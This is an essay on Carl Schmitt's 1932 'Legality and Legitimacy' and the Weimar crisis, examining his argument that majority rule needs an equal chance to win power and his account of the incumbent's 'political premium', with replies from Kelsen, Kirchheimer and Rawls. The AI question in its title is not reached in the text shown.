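# Carl Schmitt on the equal chance to win power and the advantages of holding it, with the question of advanced AI

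## Germany in 1932 and the book in which the argument appears

Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German constitutional lawyer and political theorist, and one of the best-known critics of liberalism and parliamentary government. In August 1932, less than six months before Adolf Hitler became chancellor, he published a short book called *Legalität und Legitimität* ("Legality and Legitimacy"). One chapter deals with a difficulty in majority rule. A party that wins a parliamentary majority makes the laws, but it usually also controls the police and the civil service and has the first say on what the laws mean, all of which may help it stay in power. Schmitt thought that a parliamentary state could justify its demand for obedience only while the losers could still win power, but that holding power lawfully gives the winner ways to stop them.

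Schmitt was writing about the Weimar Republic, the democracy that replaced the German monarchy after the First World War, and used the vocabulary of its constitutional lawyers.

### Legality, legitimacy and the legislative state

Legality means conformity with rules enacted by the prescribed procedure. A tax law that parliament passes with the required votes is legal even if it is foolish or cruel. Legitimacy is what makes rule rightful, or leads people to accept it as rightful. The two can coincide. Adair–Toteff (2022) recounts in *Kirchheimer and Schmitt on "Legality" and "Legitimacy"* that Schmitt and his contemporaries relied heavily on the sociologist Max Weber, who had counted legality among three types of legitimate authority, alongside tradition and personal charisma. In Weber's account, people obey an official because the official holds the post under valid rules, much as their ancestors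 obeyed a king because kings had always ruled.

Schmitt separated legality from legitimacy. French and German monarchists had done the same after 1815, when they contrasted the legitimacy of a royal house with the mere legality of what revolutionaries had enacted. Günther (2021), in *Legalität als Waffe*, complains that Schmitt only hints at what legitimacy is. Schmitt recognizes two kinds, the dynastic legitimacy of a royal line and the plebiscitary legitimacy of a people that votes directly, and in both the source of authority is supposed to exist before any statute. Legality seems artificial by comparison, because people made it and can unmake it, and Günther thinks the contrast is bound to make legality look worse. His complaint is fair about the book as a whole, but it matters less for the chapter on the equal chance, because there Schmitt examines what could justify legality on its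 own terms, without a king or a plebiscite.

Schmitt also classified states by their central activity. He had set out most of this classification in a 1931 text, which the journal Endnotes has published in English. In a jurisdictional state, judges have the last word and apply norms that nobody seriously contests. His examples were the medieval state and, to a considerable extent, English and American political thought down to his own day. A governmental state centres on the executive, like the absolute monarchies that developed from the sixteenth century on the basis of an army and a civil service. In a legislative state, general law has the highest authority, and judges leave disputed questions of justice to the legislature. The 1932 book adds the administrative state, in which officials act through measures suited to the situation at hand. Schmitt insisted that every real state is a mixture.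 He thought that an emergency reveals the dominant element: a jurisdictional state sets up summary courts, a governmental state hands over executive power, and a legislative state resorts to emergency decrees, a kind of summary lawmaking.

The parliamentary legislative state is the type of state in which general laws passed by a parliamentary majority are the highest expression of the common will. In theory, nobody rules in person. Judges and officials act "in the name of the law", and the law is the reason given to citizens for obeying them.

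In 1931 Schmitt gave a historical explanation of why people had trusted parliament with so much power. The parliaments of nineteenth-century Germany faced a monarch who kept the army and the bureaucracy, so they looked like the people's defence against the state. The jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli could write that the legislature's own composition provided the most important guarantees against unconstitutional use of its powers. Jacobson and Schlink, in *Weimar*, a collection of the period's constitutional writings, describe a similar balance in the Empire of 1871. No law could pass against the wishes of the Reichstag, the national parliament, but government, administration and army all depended on the monarch. A liberal in 1880 had less reason to worry about the advantages of holding office, since a parliamentary majority did not control the police. After the revolution of 1918 removed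 the monarch, the parties that won the Reichstag could expect to run the government as well, and the advantages of office became a problem for majority rule.

### Three articles of the Weimar Constitution

The constitution of 11 August 1919 began by declaring Germany a republic whose authority derives from the people. Preuß writes in *Carl Schmitt and the Weimar Constitution* that this created a completely new political universe. Three of the constitution's articles matter most for Schmitt's argument.

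Article 68 gave ordinary lawmaking to the Reichstag, which was elected by proportional representation. The government or the members could introduce a bill, and the Reichstag passed it by a simple majority of the votes cast. This was the normal way to make law, though the Reichsrat, the chamber of the federal states, could object to a law, and the president could send one to a referendum.

Article 76 required at least two-thirds of the members to be present for a vote on amending the constitution, and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour. About 44 percent of the whole house (two-thirds of two-thirds) could therefore in principle amend the constitution, provided that a third of the members stayed away and enough opponents attended to make the quorum.

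The article exempted no subject from amendment, and the dominant school of constitutional lawyers read it literally. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the standard commentary and whom Jacobson and Schlink call the most prominent of the traditionalists, held that the only limits on amendment were procedural, and Richard Thoma agreed. In their view, the Reichstag could abolish basic rights, the federal states or its own place in the constitution if it had the required majority. Neither man was an enemy of the republic, and their position had a democratic reason. Thoma remarked that matters whose justice can always be disputed belong with the legislator and not the judge, which Schmitt quoted with approval in 1931.

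Schmitt rejected this reading of Article 76. In his *Constitutional Theory* of 1928, he had argued that the power to amend the constitution does not include the power to replace its fundamental decisions. In 1932 he accepted his opponents' reading for the sake of argument, to see where it led. If a law may have any content, the obligation to obey it cannot come from its content and must come from something else about the system.

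Under Article 48 the president could act without waiting for a statute. The article's first paragraph allowed him to use armed force against a federal state that failed in its duties. The second let him take "necessary measures" whenever public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, and suspend seven of the basic rights for that purpose, including personal liberty, free expression, assembly and property. Lawyers call a phrase like "public safety and order" an indeterminate legal concept because the wording does not settle when it applies. Someone therefore has to decide whether it does, and under Article 48 the president was the first to do so.

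The drafters required the chancellor or a minister to countersign the president's orders, and they allowed the Reichstag to have emergency measures revoked. But the president appointed the chancellor and could dissolve the Reichstag, and up to sixty days could then pass before an election. The article also set no time limit on emergency measures, and the young socialist lawyer Otto Kirchheimer protested against this in 1932. By then lawyers generally accepted that the president could issue decrees with the force of statutes.

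### Government by decree, and two parties against the constitution

Emergency decrees had become the ordinary means of governing. Heinrich Brüning took office as chancellor in March 1930 without a parliamentary majority. When the Reichstag rejected his emergency budget measures that July, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and then issued a similar decree. Historians call Brüning's government and its successors presidential cabinets because they depended on the president's confidence and signature. The Reichstag could still revoke the decrees, but the Social Democrats mostly chose not to help it do so because they feared what would come after Brüning. Franz von Papen replaced him in June 1932 with a cabinet that had even less support in parliament.

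The election of September 1930 gave the Nazis 107 seats and the Communists 77, in a house of 577. Both parties wanted to abolish the constitution, and together they already had nearly the third of the votes needed to block any amendment to it. Yet both competed under its rules, running candidates, taking their seats and claiming every protection the law offered a party. Hitler testified before the supreme court at Leipzig that same month that his movement would come to power only by legal means, and he left little doubt that it would then remake the state.

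Brüning answered that a party is not practising legality if it announces that it will break the legal barriers once it has come to power legally. Adair–Toteff shows that Kirchheimer saw a danger in this answer. If a party's declared aims could put it outside the law before it had broken any rule, those already in power would be judging parties by their goals. He pointed to the treatment of the Communists. Police stopped their meetings and took down their placards because of what the party was thought to want, even though no specific order had been breached, while many officials and courts indulged the Nazis. Kirchheimer was on the left and not a neutral observer, but his example shows that Schmitt's political opponents, as well as Schmitt himself, were complaining about the unequal treatment of lawful parties in Germany in 1932.

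### Schmitt and his book

Schmitt taught constitutional law at Bonn and later in Berlin, and in the republic's last years he also advised the national government on constitutional matters. In October 1932 he represented it in court after it had removed the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. In his closing statement, *Prussia contra Reich*, he called the removal a mere temporary suspension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he had not supported the Nazis before Hitler came to power. He joined the party in May 1933 and soon came to be seen as the regime's "Crown Jurist". He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. Academic rivals who considered him an opportunist brought him down in 1936. He never recanted, and he held no academic post after 1945.

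Scholars still disagree about whether ambition or conviction drew Schmitt to the regime. According to the encyclopedia's entry, there is a strong case for conviction, because his hostility to liberal law and his antisemitism had prepared him for it. The entry also describes the 1932 book as a clear-sighted analysis of the breakdown of parliamentary government. Both judgements can be true, but they make it necessary to examine Schmitt's analysis separately from his recommendations.

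Schmitt borrowed the book's title from "Legalität und Legitimität", an essay published earlier that year by Kirchheimer, who had once been his favourite doctoral student. He cited the essay for the claim that parliamentary democracy now rested on its legality alone. The Kirchheimer scholar Hubertus Buchstein, whom Adair-Toteff follows on this point, says that Kirchheimer had been speaking of a particular law and that Schmitt turned his remark into a general theory. The two men met soon after the book came out and quarrelled over it, and their friendship ended.

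Schmitt stated in a prefatory note that he had finished the text on 10 July 1932. The book appeared in mid-August, after the national government had taken control of Prussia on 20 July. Adair–Toteff suspects that Schmitt added the note out of caution. Without the date, readers could more easily have taken the book for a defence of the takeover.

The current German edition of Schmitt's *Legalität und Legitimität* (2012) has only 97 pages. Near the beginning, Schmitt diagnoses the German situation as a "collapse of the parliamentary legislative state". Jeffrey Seitzer's English translation, *Legality and Legitimacy* (2004), keeps the original arrangement and adds an afterword that Schmitt wrote in 1958. An introduction compares the types of state. The first part examines the parliamentary legislative state on its own terms, with one chapter on its concept of law and another on "Legality and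 the Equal Chance for Achieving Political Power". The latter chapter contains the argument about the equal chance and the advantages of power, on pages 27 to 36 of the translation.

In the second part of the book, Schmitt identifies three "extraordinary lawgivers" in the Weimar Constitution that rival the ordinary legislature: the qualified majority required for certain protected subjects, the people voting in a referendum, and the president acting under Article 48. He argues that their ways of making law contradict the parliamentary system and had begun to displace it. Of the three, he favors the president. The translation's publisher summarizes the book as a case for a presidential regime with few, if any, practical limits. In his introduction to the translation, the political theorist John P. McCormick argues that parliaments and the rule of law are not as weak as Schmitt claimed.

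Readers have never agreed on the book's purpose. Kervégan, in *Recht und Politik in der Zeit der Demokratiekrise*, reports that Schmitt's opponents found in it the legal groundwork for a coup, whereas Schmitt presented it as an attempt to save a dying republic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in his writings of these years, his declared defence of the constitution is sometimes hard to distinguish from a call for a more authoritarian one. Ewa Atanassow, in the opening essay of Atanassow, Kaiser and colleagues' *Is Carl Schmitt Still Relevant to Contemporary Public Law?* (2025), calls him both a diagnostician of constitutional crises and an ideological catalyst for them. These suspicions apply most strongly to the second part of the book, where Schmitt presents the president as the solution. The chapter on the equal chance makes a narrower claim, which someone who rejects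 Schmitt's presidential state could still accept.

Schmitt argues that a state can ask its citizens to obey whatever a parliamentary majority enacts only if every party and opinion has an equal chance, meaning the same opportunity to become the majority by lawful means. But the party that lawfully holds power also enjoys a political premium, which consists of advantages that come from holding power and go beyond the powers the law expressly grants. It can use these advantages to deny everyone else that chance.

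## The equal chance to become the majority

The chapter in which Schmitt argues for the equal chance is polemical and does not number its steps, but there are five of them:

1. In a parliamentary legislative state, law is whatever the majority enacts by the prescribed procedure.
2. This system of legality is closed. There is no higher law to which a citizen could appeal, and so no right to resist an enactment.
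3. A majority of 51 votes therefore binds the other 49, whatever it decides.
4. The 49 have reason to put up with this only if they can become the 51 and change the law in their turn.
5. The chance of becoming the majority must therefore be open to every party and opinion, and equally open to all of them.

Without an equal chance, the first party to reach 51 percent could keep power for good. It could even outlaw the other 49 percent, since on these premises the majority also decides what counts as a crime.

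### Laws with any content, and no right to resist them

Since well before the republic, German lawyers had thought of law as whatever the correct procedure produces. *Popular Sovereignty and the Crisis of German Constitutional Law* (Caldwell, 1997) describes how Paul Laband, the school's central figure under the Empire, excluded moral and social limits on lawmaking from legal reasoning. Laband did not rank the constitution above an ordinary statute, because both expressed the will of the same state. Schmitt thought the doctrine made sense only while people trusted parliament to produce reasonable and just laws. If lawyers keep the doctrine after that trust is gone, law is "only the present decision of the momentary parliamentary majority", he wrote in a passage quoted on Goodreads.

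German courts did not fully follow the doctrine. Caldwell reports that the republic's high courts had begun to treat equality before the law as a substantive standard rather than a merely formal one. A majority that faces such courts cannot enact whatever it likes. Stronger limits on the majority give the loser of an election less to fear and make the chance of winning the next one less important. But even strong limits leave the majority a great deal to decide, such as the level of taxes, so Schmitt's question still applies.

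Schmitt and Kirchheimer gave similar accounts of the right to resist. In Kirchheimer's version, as Adair–Toteff summarises it, political thinkers of feudal times gave the people a right to resist the monarch. Democrats dropped this right because they held that in a democracy the rulers and the ruled are the same people, who have no need to resist themselves. Someone who has lost a vote by 51 to 49 may not find this convincing, and Schmitt emphasised this objection.

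Still, citizens can sometimes be right to disobey a legal order even if it contains no right of resistance. In a 1929 essay on legal formalism, which Jacobson and Schlink include in their collection, the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, one of Schmitt's main opponents, insisted that his theory establishes what the law is, not what it ought to be. A lawyer who follows Kelsen can call a statute valid without advising anyone to obey it. Schmitt's second step therefore correctly describes what a parliamentary state demands, and will send the police to enforce, but it does not prove that citizens owe the state obedience. The demand alone is enough to raise Schmitt's question, because a state that demands obedience to every statute ought to be able to give the losers a reason to obey.

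### What the equal chance is

Schmitt used the word *Chance*, which German borrowed from another language. Adair–Toteff notes that he drew attention to the word and to how often Max Weber had used it. It can mean an opportunity or a probability. Everyone who sits an examination has the same opportunity to pass, though some are almost certain to fail. Schmitt's argument depends on the word meaning opportunity, but he sometimes wrote as if he meant probability, for instance when he remarked that in calm times one can roughly calculate which side will win.

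Schmitt was also imprecise about who has the chance. He spoke of parties, but also of opinions and movements, and these can have very different chances. The Prohibition Party in the United States never won much more than 2 percent of the presidential vote, yet its central demand became part of the constitution in 1919 because politicians in the two large parties had taken it up. Individual voters have a vote, but they share in the chance, in Schmitt's sense, only through a party or opinion they support.

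The equal chance is a party's or opinion's chance to make the law. A right to speak in parliament, or a few seats there, would not be enough, because the 49 percent are supposed to be able to undo what the 51 percent have done. A party need not win a majority alone. No party won more than half the seats in any free national election of the Weimar Republic, so in practice "becoming the majority" meant finding partners.

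More exactly, a party or opinion has an equal chance of gaining a parliamentary majority if the law and the officials who apply it put no obstacle in its way that they do not also put in the way of its rivals, including the party in office. Its supporters must still persuade the voters. Schmitt gave no definition this exact, and Kirchheimer complained about the omission, but this one fits the idea's role in the argument.

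The equal chance requires equal votes. Until 1918 Prussia sorted its voters into three classes by the taxes they paid and gave each class the same weight, so a few rich men could outvote many poor ones, and a party of the poor had no equal chance. But equal votes are not enough, because a government could break up the opposition's meetings all year and still count every ballot honestly. Free speech would protect the meetings, but the party would also need access to the ballot.

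Schmitt's equal chance requires neither an equal probability of winning nor equal resources. A party that persuades more voters raises its own probability of winning and lowers everyone else's, so a state could keep the probabilities equal only by drawing lots for power. To keep resources equal, it would have to fund a fringe party of a few hundred members as generously as the Social Democrats.

### An ethnic minority, a threshold and a party without money

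Northern Ireland is a good test because one party won every election to its parliament from 1921 until London suspended it in 1972. Catholics made up about a third of the population, and most of them supported nationalist parties, which wanted a united Ireland. Catholics faced discrimination, including gerrymandered local councils. But even without discrimination, and with an equal vote for every adult, free speech and as much money as the unionists, the nationalists would still have lost every time, because people voted by community and one community was twice as large as the other.

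On the definition above, the nationalists in this simplified case have an equal chance. That chance was meant to give them a reason to accept the majority's laws, but it gives them hardly any. Schmitt's argument works only where enough voters or parties can change sides. A minority's size matters less than whether other parties are willing to govern with it. German Catholics were also about a third of the population, and their Centre Party never came near a majority, but it sat in almost every national cabinet from 1919 to 1932 because other parties needed its votes.

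An electoral threshold can leave some votes with no weight in the result, even though all votes are formally equal. Germany now normally requires 5 percent of the vote, so a party with 4.9 percent gets no seats. The equal chance survives this, at least if the threshold is low, because a party on its way to 51 percent has to pass 5 percent anyway. The Weimar system had no general threshold and gave a party roughly one seat for every 60,000 votes, and the Nazis won twelve seats in 1928 with 2.6 percent. A 5 percent rule would have denied them those seats, along with the publicity and parliamentary privileges they brought, but it would not have kept the party out in 1930, when it won 18.3 percent.

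A high threshold can do much more damage. In its 2002 election, Turkey required parties to win 10 percent of the votes to enter parliament, and only two did. The larger won almost two-thirds of the seats with 34 percent of the votes, while over 40 percent of the votes went to parties that got no seats. The rule was the same for everybody, so on a purely formal reading nobody lost an equal chance. But when Schmitt wrote of the 51 and the 49, he assumed that the 51 had more votes than the 49. A rule that can give a third of the voters power over the rest removes the justification for majority rule, whether or not each party has an equal chance.

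A party without money may stand for election on the same terms as the others but have no means of reaching voters. Alfred Hugenberg, who led the German nationalists from 1928, owned newspapers, a news agency and the country's biggest film company. No law prevented a poor party from acquiring the same. Whether Hugenberg's advantage counts against the equal chance depends on what one regards as the state's doing. The state did not give him his newspapers, but its courts and police protected his right to decide what went into them. Kelsen thought the left made too much of the capitalist press. In *On the Essence and Value of Democracy* (1929), he called its influence a quite inadequate explanation of why socialists had not won power. He thought the real reason was that the people who wanted socialism were not yet a majority.

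### Kelsen's defence of majority rule

In that book, much of which appears in Jacobson and Schlink, Kelsen also offers a justification of majority rule that does not begin with the equal chance. He starts from a person's resentment at having to obey someone no better than himself. People need binding rules to live together, so they cannot be completely free. The closest they can come is to live under rules they agree with. Requiring unanimity would guarantee this when a state is founded. But people are born into states that already have laws, and if changing a law took everyone's consent, a single person could keep all the others under a law they had come to hate.

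Suppose changing a law takes a share *q* of the votes. If a proposal passes, at most 1 − *q* of the voters opposed it. If it fails, almost *q* of them may have supported it, and they still live under a law they wanted to change. The share of voters living under a law they reject can therefore reach about *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger, and this maximum is smallest when *q* is one half. With a two-thirds requirement, the share can reach nearly 67 percent. If 40 percent of the votes were enough, it could reach 60 percent.

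Kelsen justified majority rule on the ground that as many people as possible should be free. Equality is part of this argument because no one's freedom counts for more than anyone else's. He said that equality alone does not justify majority rule, since the many outnumbering the few might only mean that they are stronger.

This defence has an obvious gap because it depends only on how many people are unfree, not on whether they are always the same people. If a fifth of the population loses every vote for fifty years, majority rule has kept the number of losers low each time but has still treated that fifth badly. In 1969 the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor supported simple majority rule with a similar calculation, showing that an individual voter would get his way most often under it. But they assumed that all voters were equally likely to favour a proposal, which a member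 of a permanent minority knows is false.

Schmitt's fourth step fills part of the gap, and Kelsen was close to it despite their quarrels. Kelsen observed that even someone who voted with the majority is no longer free once he changes his mind, and that to be free again he has to find a majority for his new opinion. Kelsen's argument for majority rule therefore also requires majorities to be replaceable, and it would fail if the incumbent could prevent new ones from forming.

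He added that parliaments do not really work by 51 people dictating to 49. A minority with no influence would eventually stop taking part, and there can be no majority without a minority, so the majority has to bargain and most laws are compromises. This was a fair description of many parliaments, and it weakens Schmitt's third step, because the 49 usually get something. But it is too optimistic as a general law. Nationalist members stayed away from the Northern Irish parliament for long periods, and the unionists governed without them.

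### Why 60 percent may be unable to repeal what 67 percent enacted

Many constitutions protect certain rules from ordinary majorities, and Schmitt objected to this with an argument about numbers. Suppose that parties holding 67 percent of the seats write into the constitution that the state must pay a subsidy to the churches. Ten years later, 60 percent of the members want to end the subsidy. That is more than enough to pass an ordinary law, but repeal takes two-thirds, so the subsidy stays, as the other 40 percent want.

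The 60 percent have become the majority, as the equal chance promised, but this does not help them. The old coalition still governs this subject, although the voters have deserted it. Schmitt also thought that the extra votes could not justify the difference. If 51 percent can speak for the whole people, it is hard to see what another 16 points add. If the people are so divided that 51 percent cannot speak for them, 67 percent cannot either.

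The Weimar rules further strengthened the minority's position by requiring two-thirds of the members to be present. The 40 percent could defeat the repeal either by voting against it or by all staying away, which would leave only 60 percent in the chamber.

Kelsen defends simple majorities because he thinks high thresholds trap people under old laws, but later in the same book he praises qualified majorities for protecting basic rights. When a qualified majority is required, parliament can restrict, say, the freedom of a religious minority only if a good part of the minority's representatives agree. Kelsen says that under certain conditions this comes closer to freedom than simple majority rule does. The two passages are compatible because a threshold's effect depends on what it protects. A threshold that protects a liberty stops new rules from being forced on people, while one that protects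 the church subsidy keeps taxpayers under a rule they already have to obey.

Schmitt's objection is therefore strongest against entrenched privileges and weak against entrenching regular elections or the secret ballot. A two-thirds rule that stops 60 percent of parliament from cancelling the next election frustrates that 60 percent, but it preserves everyone else's chance to become the majority. Schmitt could hardly reject such a rule while relying on the equal chance, since on his first premise a bare majority could abolish that chance by statute. He saw this difficulty and used it against his opponents. He called the equal chance a principle of justice on which this kind of legality depends, so a legal system that claimed to be neutral about the content of its laws could not be neutral about this principle.

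### Whether majority rule needs a homogeneous people

Schmitt also gave another justification for majority rule, which is in tension with the equal chance. He wrote that forming a common will by simple majority is sensible and tolerable if one can assume that the whole people is substantially alike. He thought a vote among such a people reveals what they all basically want, rather than subjecting some to the will of others, and the losers discover that they were mistaken about what that was. The idea comes from Rousseau.

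If a people were alike in this way, the losers would not need much of a chance to win, because the winners would already be acting for them. A divided people does need the equal chance, but if the division is deep, a permanent minority gets little from it. The two justifications therefore apply to different situations, and Schmitt moves from one to the other in the chapter without quite saying so.

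Schmitt was vague about what people must have in common. In 1926 he had written that democracy requires homogeneity and, if necessary, the elimination of what is heterogeneous. In 1933 he made *Artgleichheit*, sameness of racial kind, a basic concept of the Nazi state. The vagueness was dangerous because a government that may decide who belongs to the homogeneous people can get rid of an opposition by deciding that its members do not belong.

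Kelsen held a more modest version of the premise. He thought that majority and minority must be able to understand each other, which to him meant a relatively homogeneous culture and in particular a common language. In states with several nationalities, he wanted to leave cultural questions to bodies that each national community elects for itself, wherever its members live. He rejected the Marxist view that majority rule works only among people with the same interests. He argued that no society has ever started out with such harmony and that people have to produce it through repeated compromise. Switzerland suggests that even a common language is unnecessary, although it leaves so much to its cantons that Kelsen could have cited it as an example of his remedy.

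Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist whose 1928 essay on the subject is also in Jacobson and Schlink, thought that parliamentary politics depends on believing that one's opponents will play fair. This seems more accurate than saying it depends on likeness. People may refuse to hand over power even to opponents who are like them in almost everything, but those who disagree about religion and property can do it if they expect to get power back.

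### The reply by Kirchheimer and Leites

The most direct answer to Schmitt was *Remarks on Carl Schmitt's Legality and Legitimacy*, a 1933 essay by Kirchheimer and Nathan Leites. They first attacked the homogeneity premise. As Adair–Toteff recounts, they tied democracy to political freedoms, such as those of the press and of association, which let people form their opinions unhindered. None of this requires people to be alike. They cited a minister, not a radical, who had called the German Reich the freest of states because it tolerated the most differences of opinion. They added that German democracy had worked well enough between 1925 and 1929, when the people were no more homogeneous than in 1932.

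Kirchheimer was partly correcting himself here. De Miguel Bárcena (2023), in *Lo legal y lo legítimo*, shows that Kirchheimer's early work used Schmitt's concepts to criticise the Weimar Constitution as unable to produce a homogeneous democracy that served the workers.

They objected that Schmitt used "equal chance" in two senses. In the formal sense, it means that all citizens may vote and campaign freely, which the law can guarantee. In the material sense, it means that a minority is as likely as its opponents to reach a majority, which depends on politics, for example on whether the smaller parties can agree among themselves. They thought Schmitt slid from the formal sense to the material one and then blamed democracy for failing to guarantee what no law could. They conceded that wealth affects a party's chances and that a minority of 49 percent is worse placed than a majority of 51. But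 they called it utopian to expect the equal chance to be fully realised, and held that people have to fight for it politically as well as in court.

This refutes the idea that a parliament loses its authority whenever the parties' prospects are unequal. It also shows a gap in Schmitt's reasoning, because the claim that the 49 must be able to become the 51 does not imply that their chance must be equal to everyone else's. A party with a real but smaller chance still has a reason to wait for the next election.

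The reply is weaker against the equal chance as defined above, which concerns what the state itself does. A government that bans one party's meetings and not another's does more than fall short of a utopia, as Kirchheimer knew from the treatment of the Communists. So the fifth step still holds as a ban on the state rigging the contest, though not as a promise of equal prospects. The fourth step also holds, but the hope of winning is only one reason for the losers to accept a law. They may also accept it because their rights are secure, or because they gained something in the bargaining over it.

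### Rawls on money and permanent minorities

The American philosopher John Rawls treated the problem of unequal means more systematically. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguished a liberty from what it is worth to the person who has it. A rich man and a poor man may have the same right to stand for office, but it is worth more to the rich man. Rawls accepted such differences for most liberties, but he required that the political liberties have what he called their fair value, meaning that citizens with similar talent and motivation should have roughly the same chance of influencing decisions and gaining office, whatever their social class. He proposed public funding of parties and limits on campaign spending, and criticised the US Supreme Court's 1976 decision to strike down such spending limits.

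Rawls gave this chance to citizens, whereas Schmitt gave his equal chance to parties and opinions. A party that few people want to join has no complaint under Rawls's principle, however badly it does. A party of poor people does have one if it lacks the money to make itself heard, even when no official has acted against it. On this point Rawls is closer to Kirchheimer than to Schmitt. Rawls also asked less of the electoral contest than Schmitt did, because in his theory the basic liberties limit what a majority may enact, so losing an election puts less at risk.

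Rawls thought that citizens of a reasonably just state must usually obey laws they consider unjust, since any workable constitution will sometimes produce such laws. But he added the condition that, over time, the burden of unjust laws should fall more or less evenly on different groups, which neither Schmitt's equal chance nor Kelsen's arithmetic ensures. He concluded that the duty to comply becomes doubtful for permanent minorities that have suffered injustice for many years. Minorities may be in that position even if every election has been fair.

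## The political premium: discretion, presumed legality and immediate enforcement

Schmitt's German phrase for the political premium is *Prämie auf den legalen Machtbesitz*, which Seitzer translates as "premium on the legal possession of power". A *Prämie* here is a bonus, like extra pay on top of an agreed wage.

Schmitt found three parts in the political premium. The incumbent decides what vague legal terms mean in the case at hand. If people doubt that the decision is lawful, it counts as lawful until someone shows otherwise. Officials carry it out at once, even when the law allows those affected to challenge it in court.

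The bonus comes from holding power lawfully, so a usurper does not get it. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official, chancellor. The elected government fled. Kapp had the ministries and the soldiers, but most senior civil servants would not work for him, and the central bank refused him money that a lawfully appointed chancellor could have obtained with a signature. A general strike helped to end his rule within a week.

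### Vague words, doubtful acts and quick enforcement

Legislators write terms like "public safety", "danger" and "emergency" into statutes because they cannot foresee every case. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. A mob burning down a town hall clearly endangers public safety. A march by two thousand party members through a district where most people hate them is debatable, so an official can allow or ban it without misreading the law. This freedom to decide debatable cases is what Schmitt means by discretion.

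The official can also treat parties differently. Suppose a police chief bans twelve of twenty Communist marches and two of twenty Nazi ones. He may be able to justify each ban by citing the route, the crowd or last month's brawl. A court that examines the bans one at a time may find nothing unlawful, although the forty decisions together have denied one party an equal chance. Kirchheimer made this kind of complaint about the police in 1932.

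Under the presumption of legality, a citizen who disputes an order has to get it set aside, and it binds him until then. Otto Mayer, whose textbook of the 1890s shaped German administrative law, taught that an authority, by acting, attests that the conditions for its act are met. Vague terms make this presumption more valuable to the incumbent. As Adair–Toteff paraphrases Schmitt, a word like "emergency" is hard to define, so people question how the government uses it and come to doubt whether its measures are legal. Such doubts do much less harm to a government whose doubtful acts stand than to a private person who has to prove a right.

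People other than judges also presume that official acts are legal. When a superior sends a constable to close a meeting hall, neither the constable nor the hall's owner knows how a court will rule on the order two months later. The owner loses an evening's rent if he obeys an order that turns out to be unlawful, but he may lose his licence if he disobeys one that turns out to be lawful. Most people in his position will obey, whatever they think of the government.

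An immediately enforceable order takes effect while the dispute over it is still going on. Immediate enforceability often accompanies the presumption of legality, but either can exist without the other. A tax law may presume that an assessment is correct and still let the taxpayer delay payment until the appeal is over. Police may arrest a suspect on the spot, although the court will presume him innocent. An incumbent gains most from having both, because the opponent then suffers the effects of the order while trying to prove that it is wrong.

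### A newspaper ban that was unlawful and still worked

An invented case shows how discretion, presumed legality and immediate enforcement combine. A statute allows the interior minister to ban a newspaper for up to 30 days if it "endangers public safety". Three weeks before an election, the main opposition paper accuses the government of planning to cut pensions. The minister declares that the article could provoke riots and bans the paper for the full 30 days. Police occupy the printing works that evening. The publisher sues, but the paper is still banned when the election takes place on day 21. The ban expires on day 30, and on day 60 the court annuls it because there was never any real danger of riots.

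The publisher has won, and the ban was unlawful from the start, but it still stopped the paper from publishing for the rest of the campaign. Although the court can order the state to pay for the lost sales, it cannot make up for the three weeks in which voters might have read about their pensions.

Each part of the premium helped the minister. The vague term gave him a power he could invoke before the election. He could not have acted in time if the statute had allowed a ban only after a court had convicted an editor of incitement. Because the law presumed the ban to be legal, the police and the printers had a reason to go along with it, and the publisher had to start the lawsuit. Immediate enforcement kept the paper off the streets while the case was pending. If the publisher's complaint had automatically suspended the ban, the paper would have appeared throughout the campaign, however slow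 the court was.

The paper loses as many days of the campaign as the smallest of three numbers: the days until the election, the length of the ban, and the days until a court lifts it. Here these are 21, 30 and 60, so it loses 21 days. If the court ruled in half the time, on day 30, the paper would still lose 21 days. If it ruled on day 10, the paper would regain 11 days of the campaign. A faster ruling therefore helps the opposition's campaign only if it comes before the election.

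The minister also risked little. Annulling an order does not punish the person who gave it, and he may have honestly believed that riots were likely. The publisher could ask for a new election, but courts commonly want evidence that the irregularity could have changed the result, and nobody can say how many people would have voted differently if the paper had appeared.

The ban might also have failed. Voters sometimes sympathise with a paper that the government has closed, and other papers could have repeated the accusation. The premium gives an incumbent opportunities, but how much they help depends on the voters and their other sources of news.

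Schmitt's first readers would have found the example familiar. In 1922, after right-wing extremists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, the republic had passed a law for its own protection that let the authorities ban a daily newspaper for up to four weeks. The law was meant to defend democracy, but a minister with other aims could have used the same kind of power.

### Fame, abuse, entrenchment and the state of exception

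Political scientists use "incumbency advantage" for everything that helps people in office win elections, including name recognition, larger donations and credit for new roads. The political premium is the part that comes from control of the state's powers, such as the power to order the police to close a newspaper. A film star or a rich challenger may have fame or money, but neither can give that order. The equal chance remains intact if voters simply prefer a familiar name.

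The premium also differs from abuse of office. A minister who has ballot boxes stuffed commits a crime, but the minister in the newspaper case gains the same three weeks whether he wanted to silence a critic or sincerely feared riots. Schmitt wrote that the premium shows its full effect in the "proper use" of extraordinary powers, so he did not think it depended on bad faith. In practice the premium and abuse overlap, because vague terms help to hide bad motives, and a court can rarely tell why the minister called the article dangerous.

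Entrenchment makes a rule or an officeholder harder to replace than it would be under ordinary majority voting. The constitutional church subsidy that 60 percent of a parliament cannot repeal is entrenched, and it stays in force without any official having to use discretion. An entrenched rule can outlast the party that made it by decades. The premium, by contrast, passes to the winner when the incumbent loses an election. The greatest danger is that an incumbent will use the premium to entrench itself, for example by banning its strongest rival, and so never have to pass it on.

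Schmitt's most famous related idea is the sovereign decision. His *Political Theology* (1922) opens by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the state of exception, a danger so extreme that the legal order has to be suspended to save it. Such decisions are rare and by definition go beyond ordinary law, whereas the premium works inside the law and is available every day, to a district police chief as well as to a president. But the two become hard to distinguish when a constitution itself provides for emergencies, as the Weimar constitution did in Article 48. Under that article, the president interpreted a vague term much as the police chief does, with far greater consequences.

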